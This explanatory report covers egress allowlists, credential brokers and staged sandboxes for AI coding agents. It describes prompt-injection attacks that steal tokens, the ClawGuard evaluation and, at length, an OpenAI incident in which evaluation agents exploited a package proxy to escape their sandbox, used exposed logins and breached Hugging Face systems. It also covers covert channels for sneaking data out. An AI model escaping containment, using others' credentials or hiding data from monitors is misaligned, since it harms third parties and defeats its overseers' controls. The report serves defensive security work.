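HTTPS encrypts a request between the program and the service. A proxy can pass the encrypted data along unread, or it can decrypt the request, inspect it and encrypt it again:

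| Information | Without decryption | With decryption |
|---|---|---|
| Host name and port | Visible | Visible |
| Time and amount of data | Visible | Visible |
| Path and method | Hidden | Visible |
| Account or key | Hidden | Visible |
| Content | Hidden | Visible |

In GitHub's example, a planted comment tells the agent to run a command that sends its repository token to evil.com as part of a web address. Squid refuses the CONNECT request, so the token never leaves the machine. GitHub says the log then contains the full address, but without decryption Squid receives only the host name and port. The developer would therefore learn that the agent tried to contact evil.com, but not what it tried to send.

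A rule that checks more of a request can separate legitimate traffic from theft more precisely. IP addresses are the weakest basis for a rule. *AgentBouncer* (2026) points out that installing a package and sending data to an attacker both look like a connection to an IP address on port 443. Services also change their addresses, so *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for running agents on clusters of servers, uses host names instead.

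A host name identifies a service but not whose account on it the agent is contacting. *Caging the Agents* (2026), a design for healthcare agents, permits some of them to contact hooks.slack.com, which programs use to post messages to Slack. Every company's Slack channels share that host, and the URL path determines which channel gets the message. A rule that checks only the host would therefore let an agent post to an attacker's channel.

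A path rule can restrict the agent to the company's own repository or channel. The training environments in *Avalon-M1* needed such rules because a public server for Go packages also offered later versions of the code that the model was supposed to fix. The proxy checks its rules in order, so the rules that block those packages come before the rule that allows the server in general.

A rule that filters requests by HTTP method can separate reading from writing. Allowing only GET requests, which normally fetch data, lets the agent download packages but not publish them. However, a GET request can still carry data out in its URL, so the rule doesn't fully prevent leaks.

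A request with the right host, path and method can still reach the wrong account, because many services use the same path for all customers and identify them by their key. An attacker can put his own key in the planted instructions so that the agent sends its data to his account. A broker prevents this by replacing the credential in the agent's request with the company's own.

Decryption requires programs in the sandbox to accept a certificate from the proxy, and it breaks programs that accept only the service's original certificate. The proxy also handles everything in plain text, which makes it a more valuable target. GitHub leaves decryption off by default. When a user turns it on, the firewall creates a new certificate for each run, valid for at most a day. INNOQ's setup avoids decryption because every program's list of trusted certificates would have needed changing. But Infisical explains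 that a proxy can't add a credential to a request it can't read. A company whose broker adds credentials to repository requests has therefore already accepted these drawbacks for that service, and path and method rules there add little further trouble.

### The allowlist for the migration

The nightly job needs four destinations:

| Destination | Needed for | Narrowest practical rule |
|---|---|---|
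| Database proxy | Running script 114 | One address and port; the proxy accepts only this script |
| Package mirror | Packages that "make migrate" loads | GET requests only |
| Repository service | Fetching the project and opening the pull request | One repository, through the broker, under the company's account |
| Model provider | Every step of the agent's loop | One host and path, under the company's account |

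The database needs its own firewall rule because it doesn't use HTTP. GitHub's firewall drops all other protocols, so the migration would fail there without one. The list also has to cover the company's internal network, where a hijacked agent could otherwise look for other databases.

The package mirror is a server the company runs, with copies of the package versions it has approved. INNOQ's list includes public registries, where anyone can publish, and its author admits that this leaves some risk of malicious packages. If the company builds the packages into the virtual machine beforehand, it can drop the mirror from its list.

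The agent needs the model provider at every step, and the provider receives everything the model reads, including any customer rows. Before it runs the job, the company should decide whether it trusts the provider with those rows. If the provider requires a key, a proxy outside the sandbox can hold it. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes this arrangement for its own agents, with the model tokens in a separate container.

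Everything else stays off the list, including the payment service. An agent that finds a forgotten payment key could not use it from the sandbox, so the rule also limits an agent that oversteps its task even when no attacker is involved.

### What the broker and the egress rule add to each other

Suppose planted text leads the agent to run a harmful command. What the command can do depends on who holds the secret and whether egress is open:

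| Secret held by | Egress | Can it copy the secret out? | Can it misuse the access? | Can it send out other data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Open | Yes, to anyone | Yes, and so can whoever receives the secret | Yes, to anyone |
| Agent | Default-deny | Only through a permitted destination | Yes, at permitted services | Only through a permitted destination |
| Broker | Open | No | Yes, for requests the broker forwards | Yes, to anyone |
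| Broker | Default-deny | No | Yes, for requests the broker forwards | Only through a permitted destination |

The table assumes that the agent has no other copy of the secret and can't use the broker to create a new one.

An egress rule alone stops the command from posting the database password to the stranger's server, but the command can still put it in the pull request. The sample configuration in GitHub's firewall documentation has this weakness because it gives the agent a repository token and permits connections to GitHub. NVIDIA warns that exposed secrets remain a risk even with network controls. A broker solves this problem because the command never receives the password.

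With a broker alone, the command can query the customers table through the broker and upload the result anywhere. The egress rule limits the command to permitted destinations, which the company can watch and restrict further. Each control covers a route that the other leaves open, so the case for using both is strong when the agent handles secrets as well as private data, as it does here.

Neither control stops the command from misusing access the agent legitimately has. For example, the command could still delete the customers table if the database account and its proxy allow it.

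### Who writes the list

People can write a fixed list of allowed hosts, which may be short if the work is steady. The list in INNOQ's article has 12 entries and has rarely needed changes. *Caging the Agents* gives each role its own list, so research agents can reach GitHub but not Slack, and operations agents the reverse. *Avalon-M1* also has an audit mode, which logs what the rules would refuse without blocking anything. The company could run the migration in this mode for a few nights to find missing entries. Somebody still has to check the log before copying hosts from it, because it would also include any unwanted connections.

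A fixed list is harder to write for an agent whose work changes every day. *ClawGuard* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) has a model draft a list for each task. Before the agent uses any tool, the model receives only the user's request and proposes rules for network destinations, files and commands. The user can edit these rules, but fixed rules, such as a ban on reading SSH keys, always take priority. Code then checks every tool call, refusing it if any part matches a forbidden pattern and permitting it if every part matches a permitted one. Otherwise, it asks the user and refuses the call if nobody answers in time.

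In the paper's example, a user asks for a summary of some blog posts, and the draft rules permit access only to the address that hosts them. One post contains an instruction to send the agent's SSH key to another site. ClawGuard blocks the command because both the command and the key file are forbidden, so the example doesn't show whether the network rule alone would have stopped the theft.

Zhao and colleagues tested ClawGuard with five models on six collections of attacks. In the three collections that hide instructions in add-ons or tools, the average share of attacks stopped rose from 56.7% to 86.7%, from 62.1% to 89.5%, and from 75.9% to 94.2%. In the other three, which plant text in web pages and files, the models stopped at least 92.8% of attacks without ClawGuard and at least 99% with it. These gains come from all of ClawGuard's checks together, so they don't isolate the effect of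 the network list. Every action that needed a user's approval was refused during the tests, so a user who approves carelessly would get less protection.

The same strictness also prevents some useful work. Agents kept 87.4% of their normal success on harmless tasks when every approval request was refused, and 95.1% with up to three approvals per task. Coding was affected least, keeping 94.9% without approvals, while web browsing kept 78.5%. The quality of the list also depends on the model that drafts it. Without approvals, DeepSeek-V3.2 lost 21.6% of its normal success, compared with 8.1% for GPT-5.4.

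Zhao and colleagues describe six attacks that still got past ClawGuard, although none succeeded with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in their results. One is an instruction to skip the review of any environmentally friendly website and return a high score. These attacks distort the agent's answer without contacting a forbidden host, so no rule on outbound traffic could catch them.

ClawGuard also checks tool calls rather than network traffic, so it would miss a connection that a package opens while "make migrate" runs. It is safer to have a model draft the list of allowed destinations, a person approve it, and a proxy enforce it. Having a model draft the list is hardly worthwhile for a nightly migration, because the four destinations stay the same.

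### Stages without a network

A single step of an agent's work often needs private data, untrusted content and a network connection together, as Wang and Zheng point out, so one sandbox around that step can't keep them apart. They suggest dividing the task into Sandlock's stages and giving the stage that reads untrusted content no network. The migration could have four stages:

| Stage | Reads | Its commands can contact |
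|---|---|---|
| Install | The project's list of packages | Package mirror |
| Read the issue | The stranger's text | Nothing |
| Migrate | Script 114 and the customers table | Database proxy |
| Report | The migration's result | Repository broker |

The commands in the second stage have no network access, but the model usually runs on its provider's servers, so the software that calls it must still send the issue there. That software should run outside the sandbox so that the commands can't use its connection. Each stage also needs a fresh context. Otherwise, the stranger's instructions would stay in the message list and reach the stages that have network access.

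If a planted instruction takes effect in the second stage, the command can't reach the database or the internet. A malicious package from the first stage could still run during the migration, but it could contact only the database proxy. Anything one stage passes to the next needs a separate check. Wang and Zheng also warn that Sandlock enforces whatever division the developer chooses, even a bad one. If the second stage turns out to need a web page, someone has to redesign the task or give up the separation.

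When a task moves between stages, the new network rules have to be in force before the next stage starts. Otherwise a program could briefly keep using the old permissions. In *Avalon-M1*, the command that changes a sandbox's network rules returns only once the new rules are in force.

The INNOQ article describes a similar division, made by hand. Its author runs long coding tasks in the virtual machine without web search and takes questions that need current information to a browser chatbot that has almost no access to private data. The coding agents now run with their permission prompts off. That seems reasonable for a machine with little to steal, but the migration can change real customer records, so script 114 still needs approval.

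### What it costs

The best available figures come from Davidovich and colleagues, who ran 12 coding agents on 89 tasks, first without restrictions, then without administrator rights, and finally with further limits on privileges, a mostly read-only disk and a list of 205 permitted domains. Under the strictest rules, every agent's success rate fell, by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and the cost per task rose by 16% to 167%.

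The network list probably caused less than half of the drop in success. On the 82 tasks that remained possible, average success fell from 72.5% to 66.9% when the agents lost administrator rights, and only to 65.1% when the network list and the other limits were added. Of the seven tasks that became impossible, one failed because of the network list alone, as it needed a file from the model-hosting service Hugging Face, which wasn't on the list.

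Blocked connections were still common. In the strictest setting, the network rules blocked agents in 500 of the 2,051 runs with complete logs, an average of 10.5 times in each of those 500 runs. In one statistics task, the main source of packages for the programming language R was not on the list of permitted servers. The agents tried one mirror after another until they found the package on a permitted Ubuntu server.

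Davidovich and colleagues ran two tasks 100 times each with and without the full restrictions, which roughly tripled the median cost of both tasks. The success rate stayed at 84% on one task but fell from 90% to 29% on the other. Nearly all the extra cost came from agents working around the restrictions by building tools from source code or finding substitute data. Substitute data can also be wrong, so the company should tell the migration agent which hosts it may use and have it stop and report any refused connection. The agents in the study weren't warned of the limits and received only a bare error. Clearer refusal messages might reduce the waste, but the study didn't test this.

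Problems caused by blocked documentation are harder to count. An agent without web access relies on what its model learned in training, which may describe an older version of the database. To avoid this, the company can put the relevant manual in the project folder. Approving a new destination can also take time, and *Caging the Agents* mentions temporary exceptions and changing addresses as maintenance problems.

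Lengthening the list after every failed install is a poor solution, as the 205 domains covered only 9 of the 30 that the tasks' standard solutions used. Some entries also cover cloud storage where anyone can open an account. A developer who wants the nightly job to finish may add a whole domain when one path would do, and nobody complains about an entry that is too broad. The company should record the reason for each entry and give every exception an expiry date, so that somebody has to ask for it again.

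## How can data still leave through an allowlist?

The allowlist for the nightly migration limits a command to four services, but it doesn't control what those services do with the command's requests. Data can still get out if a permitted service passes it on or stores it where a stranger can read it, or if the filter has a fault. A program can also convey data through something not designed for communication, such as how long it takes to finish.

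### A permitted service with wider reach

A package server often has its own internet connection, because it downloads packages from public registries. If a sandboxed command can make that server fetch other addresses, the command can reach the internet through it. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026) draws the general rule that if a program can take over a service on the allowlist, it can reach everything that service can reach.

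In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI got around an allowlist through the one service it permitted. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws, and it ran them as agents in sandboxes without direct internet access. The only outside service they could contact was a package proxy, JFrog's Artifactory. According to OpenAI's incident report, previously unknown flaws in the proxy let the agents send requests through it to the open internet. One agent had first taken control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to connect directly, but OpenAI's outbound controls blocked the connection.

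The agents inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to their test tasks. They found login tokens that Hugging Face users had exposed online and used them together with flaws in Hugging Face's own systems. Between 11 and 13 July they ran commands on 41 of the production workers that process Hugging Face's datasets. They also copied four private code repositories. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* adds up the daily totals in Hugging Face's account and gets 17,613 actions from 9 July until the company cut off access on 13 July.

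OpenAI had already repaired the proxy once. On 5 July, its staff found that agents had gained administrator rights on the proxy and took it offline. They rebuilt it without the login that all the sandboxes had shared, blocked the vulnerable functions and reported the flaw to JFrog. The evaluations resumed on 7 July, and early the next day agents reached the internet through a different flaw. In the release notes for its corrected version, JFrog credited OpenAI with finding eight flaws (Willison, 2026, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*). Patching quickly is necessary, but it only removes flaws that somebody has already found.

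After linking its agents to the breach on 20 July, OpenAI blocked all outbound traffic from these sandboxes and then removed the proxy. It now requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines behind two independent layers of network controls. It is also isolating, restricting or replacing the services that this code can still reach. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October, also describes offline environments for training and evaluation.

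GitLab advises treating any internal service that untrusted code can reach as if it faced the internet. A build program only downloads files, so the company can block the proxy's administrative functions. It can also allow the proxy to connect only to the registries it serves, and set an alarm for unusual traffic such as bulk uploads.

The company's package mirror can be stricter still, because it holds only approved copies. Somebody can fill it during the day, so it needs no internet connection at two in the morning. An agent that took over the mirror could not reach the internet through it, but might replace a package that a later job will load. OpenAI's agents did replace a file in the proxy's store, but OpenAI found no sign that another job had used the altered file. Rebuilding the mirror from a protected copy before each run would remove such changes.

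### What the incident shows about ordinary agents

The conditions at OpenAI were unusual. The agents' task was to exploit flaws, they ran without the safeguards that customers' agents have, and some had far more time to reason than OpenAI's products allow. The 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and those made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in messages they left on the proxy. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments after the incident, its production software and instructions could cut the tendency to attack infrastructure more than 100-fold. OpenAI was evaluating its own safeguards, but the result suggests that an ordinary coding agent would rarely attack its package server.

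However, the trouble started with an ordinary spreadsheet task, not a hacking task. In May an agent in a training run couldn't open the files linked to a spreadsheet it had to complete. It tried to break through the proxy to get them and failed, but by 26 May other agents had succeeded. A missing file was apparently reason enough to attack the proxy. OpenHands' *Agent Sandboxing*, from a company that makes coding agents, warns that agents in production can behave the same way. In the migration, planted text could give the agent a reason to attack the mirror even if it would never have done so on its own.

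The incident therefore strongly suggests that a permitted service needs as much protection as the sandbox, but it is only weak evidence of how often ordinary agents will attack one. It also supports default-deny rules, because the direct connection failed and the agents had to find an unknown flaw to get around the block.

### Accounts that belong to someone else

A filter that checks only host names allows uploads to any account on a permitted service, so data can reach the wrong person even when the service works as intended.

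OpenAI's agents used other people's accounts in this way. They used an exposed login to one customer's account at a storage company and kept files and stolen credentials there for four days. They also copied a private 16 MB archive, split into five encrypted parts, into a public Hugging Face dataset. A scanner that searches uploads for names or keys would have found nothing in those parts.

The remedy is to tie each allowlist entry to an account and a request method. The migration's broker already limits the agent to one repository under the company's account. The firewall described in Vercel's *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* can check a request's host, path and method before it adds the credential.

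Limiting an allowlist to the company's own account doesn't help if strangers can read that account. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026) describes how Elad Meged of the security company Novee tested agents that three vendors run in their own public repositories. Anthropic's agent disclosed secrets because one check approved commands that looked safe, and the next step published their output by default. Anthropic made a fix for each attack Meged reported, but his last attack still recovered secrets without connecting to an attacker's server.

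An allowlist could not have prevented that, because the agent's job was to post on that page. The company can keep secrets away from any job that reads strangers' text and publishes its results, or it can make the repository private, though every colleague and contractor with access could still see the output.

### Faults in the filter

On 12 October 2026 the security company AIR disclosed a flaw in Vercel Sandbox, a service that runs code in isolated virtual machines. Checking digital certificates could lead an approved server to contact an unapproved one and pass data to it. Smalley (2026), in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*, reports Vercel's response only through AIR's co-founder, Niv Hoffman, who said Vercel had asked for time because it did not yet know how to fix the problem. Vercel did not immediately reply to Smalley. AIR had found no evidence that anyone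 had exploited the flaw, but could not rule it out.

Vercel had earlier set up a $1 million challenge for hackers to test the sandbox, including its network controls, so the flaw is hard to blame on neglect.

The usual remedy is a second filter, built differently and run outside the agent's own software. VPNCentral's *Claude Code sandbox bypass could expose credentials and source code* recommends this after two flaws in the network restrictions of Claude Code's sandbox. A second filter would catch a connection to an unlisted server that the first had let through. It probably would not have caught the Vercel leak, because the sandbox itself contacted only an approved server, which a second filter with the same list would also have allowed. Until a fix exists, a customer can remove the entries that the job doesn't need and keep secrets out of the sandbox.

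### Channels not meant for communication

Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) explains how a borrowed program can release data even when it cannot write files or send messages. If the program sends its owner a bill for each use, it can hide data in the amount. It can also send data by varying its load on the computer while another program measures the slowdown. Lampson calls this second kind of route a covert channel because nobody intended it to carry information.

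An agent can also leak data through an allowed pull request by encoding it in the choice of words. If a night's report has ten places where either of two words would do, each choice can carry one bit, so the report can carry ten bits that a reviewer would never notice.

OpenAI tested covert channels with its own agents in October. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel* reports that agents in separate virtual machines, with no network link or shared writable files, exchanged made-up secrets by timing the hardware they shared. OpenAI had asked them to do this, and in most tests it pointed them to the channel or gave them a method, so the results give no reason to think that agents do it unprompted. Most of the channels were slow, and the method needs a cooperating program on the same physical machine.

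Lampson's remedy was to let the person using the program determine everything that enters such a channel. For the migration, separate software could write the report from a few fixed values and publish it at 02:30 every night, regardless of when the job finished. The company could also run the job on a machine it shares with nobody. That costs more, and nobody can list every signal a program might send, so the practical aim is to make the remaining channels slow.

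### Why volume limits protect databases better than keys

How much a slow channel matters depends on the size of what the company is protecting. Suppose the repository token is 40 random characters, each drawn from 64 symbols:

```
64 = 2^6, so each character carries 6 bits
40 × 6 = 240 bits
240 / 8 = 30 bytes
```

At ten hidden bits a night, the pull requests would reveal the whole token in 24 nights. The customers table is far larger. With 41,200 rows of about 100 bytes each, it comes to roughly 4.1 MB. The table below shows how long each would take to leave at three different rates:

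| Rate | Token (30 bytes) | 200 customers (20 KB) | Whole table (4.1 MB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit per second | 4 minutes | 44 hours | 381 days |
| 1 KB per night | First night | 20 nights | About 11 years |
| 1 MB per night | First night | First night | 5 nights |

A limit of 1 MB a night would slow the theft of the whole table enough for somebody to notice, but it would not stop the theft of the token or of a sample of two hundred customers. No workable limit can stop the 30-byte token, because even a short pull request is longer. The archive that OpenAI's agents uploaded was more than 500,000 times the size of the token. A volume limit also has to count the total a job sends, or a program can avoid it by splitting a file into parts.

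Replacing the secret often is a better defence against a slow channel. If the company creates a new database account for each run and deletes it afterwards, an attacker has to get the whole password out and use it before the run ends. A channel that carries ten bits a night is too slow for that. Replacing secrets doesn't protect data such as customers' addresses, which stay sensitive after the run.

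### Alarms, and secrets outside the sandbox

Logs and alarms can reveal a leak through any of these routes, but they only help if somebody acts on them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs. On 27 June, for example, a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the internal network. Staff traced the activity to the evaluation and advised that there was no need to stop it.

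OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that when OpenAI replayed the July activity, the new system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The replay is an easy test because OpenAI designed the system with knowledge of this incident.

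In September, a model in training reached the internet through an error in the name-lookup settings. The system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. But staff did not stop the run until about two and a half hours after confirming the alert, according to *Agent是关不住的* (2026) from the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网. OpenAI then paused the training, evaluation and use of its strongest models with tools for 11 days.

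Even at one bit per second, 37 tokens can be sent in two and a half hours. If a person has to respond to an alarm, they can usually stop most of a database from leaving, but rarely a key, because a key is so short. OpenAI is working on software that ends an evaluation if nobody answers the alert. The nightly migration needs the same safeguard because its developer is asleep when it runs. The drawback is that a false alarm will sometimes stop a harmless migration.

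Keeping the secret out of the sandbox protects it from all these channels, because a command can't send a secret it never receives, but it also makes the broker's own rules more important. Docker Sandboxes keeps credentials in a proxy on the host, and until version 0.55.0 a change to a third-party add-on could make that proxy send them to destinations the developer had not approved. PCQuest's *AI API keys at risk* reports that the flaw affected connections to 13 services, that Docker fixed it on 30 November 2026, and that the published findings do not confirm widespread exploitation. A company that uses a broker therefore has to patch it promptly and give it narrow credentials, as it would for a package proxy.

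The company can also limit the data that reaches the agent. Script 114 runs inside the database, so the agent needs only the script's success or failure status and the number of rows changed. If the database proxy returns nothing else, the agent has no customer addresses to leak. An agent investigating bad postcodes will need some rows, so the other remedies matter more for that job.

### Do allowlists give false assurance?

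Critics argue that an allowlist makes people feel safer than they are. Their clearest example is Bedrock Code Interpreter, a sandbox from Amazon Web Services (AWS). In March 2026, researchers at Phantom Labs got data out of it through domain name lookups while it still showed network access as off. A customer who relied on the name of the network setting would have been wrong about what it blocked. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Flaw in AWS Bedrock Code Interpreter Raises Alarms* reports that AWS considered this intended behaviour and changed the documentation, not the product.

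OpenAI's engineers seem to have made a similar mistake. According to The Stack, they worked on strengthening the sandbox but paid too little attention to the package proxy. Rafe Pilling of the security company Sophos told IT Brew that such tests belong in an environment with no internet connection. That is sensible for models told to attack software, but the migration agent has to reach its model provider and the repository.

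In TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, the chief executive of Coder, which sells development environments, blames poor configuration instead. He argues that the July incident would have gone very differently in a properly configured sandbox. He favours a scale that rates each part of a sandbox from 0, for no enforcement, to 4, for limits built into its structure. A proxy setting that a program can ignore would score 1. Such ratings would expose weak products, but a network boundary could still score well even if a service on its allowlist had an unknown flaw.

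GitLab also concludes that existing controls still work and that companies need to write their allowlists more carefully. The connection refused in July supports this, as does GitHub's example, in which the proxy stops a planted command from connecting to an unlisted server.

The claim that allowlists stop most accidental leaks is harder to support. The blocked connections that Davidovich and colleagues recorded included harmless package searches, and nobody seems to have counted what share of real leaks an allowlist would prevent. Many of the accidental leaks on record, including the settings files that Apiiro found, reached the public through GitHub. A coding agent's allowlist almost always permits GitHub, so it would have stopped few of these leaks.

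The evidence supports using an allowlist to block simple transfers to unlisted servers, which it does reliably. A capable attacker can still get data out by finding a flaw or misusing a permitted service, so an allowlist protects less than its defenders sometimes claim. Critics are right that a setting's name doesn't prove what it blocks, so before the first migration the company should test whether a name lookup, a direct connection and an upload to a second account it owns all fail.
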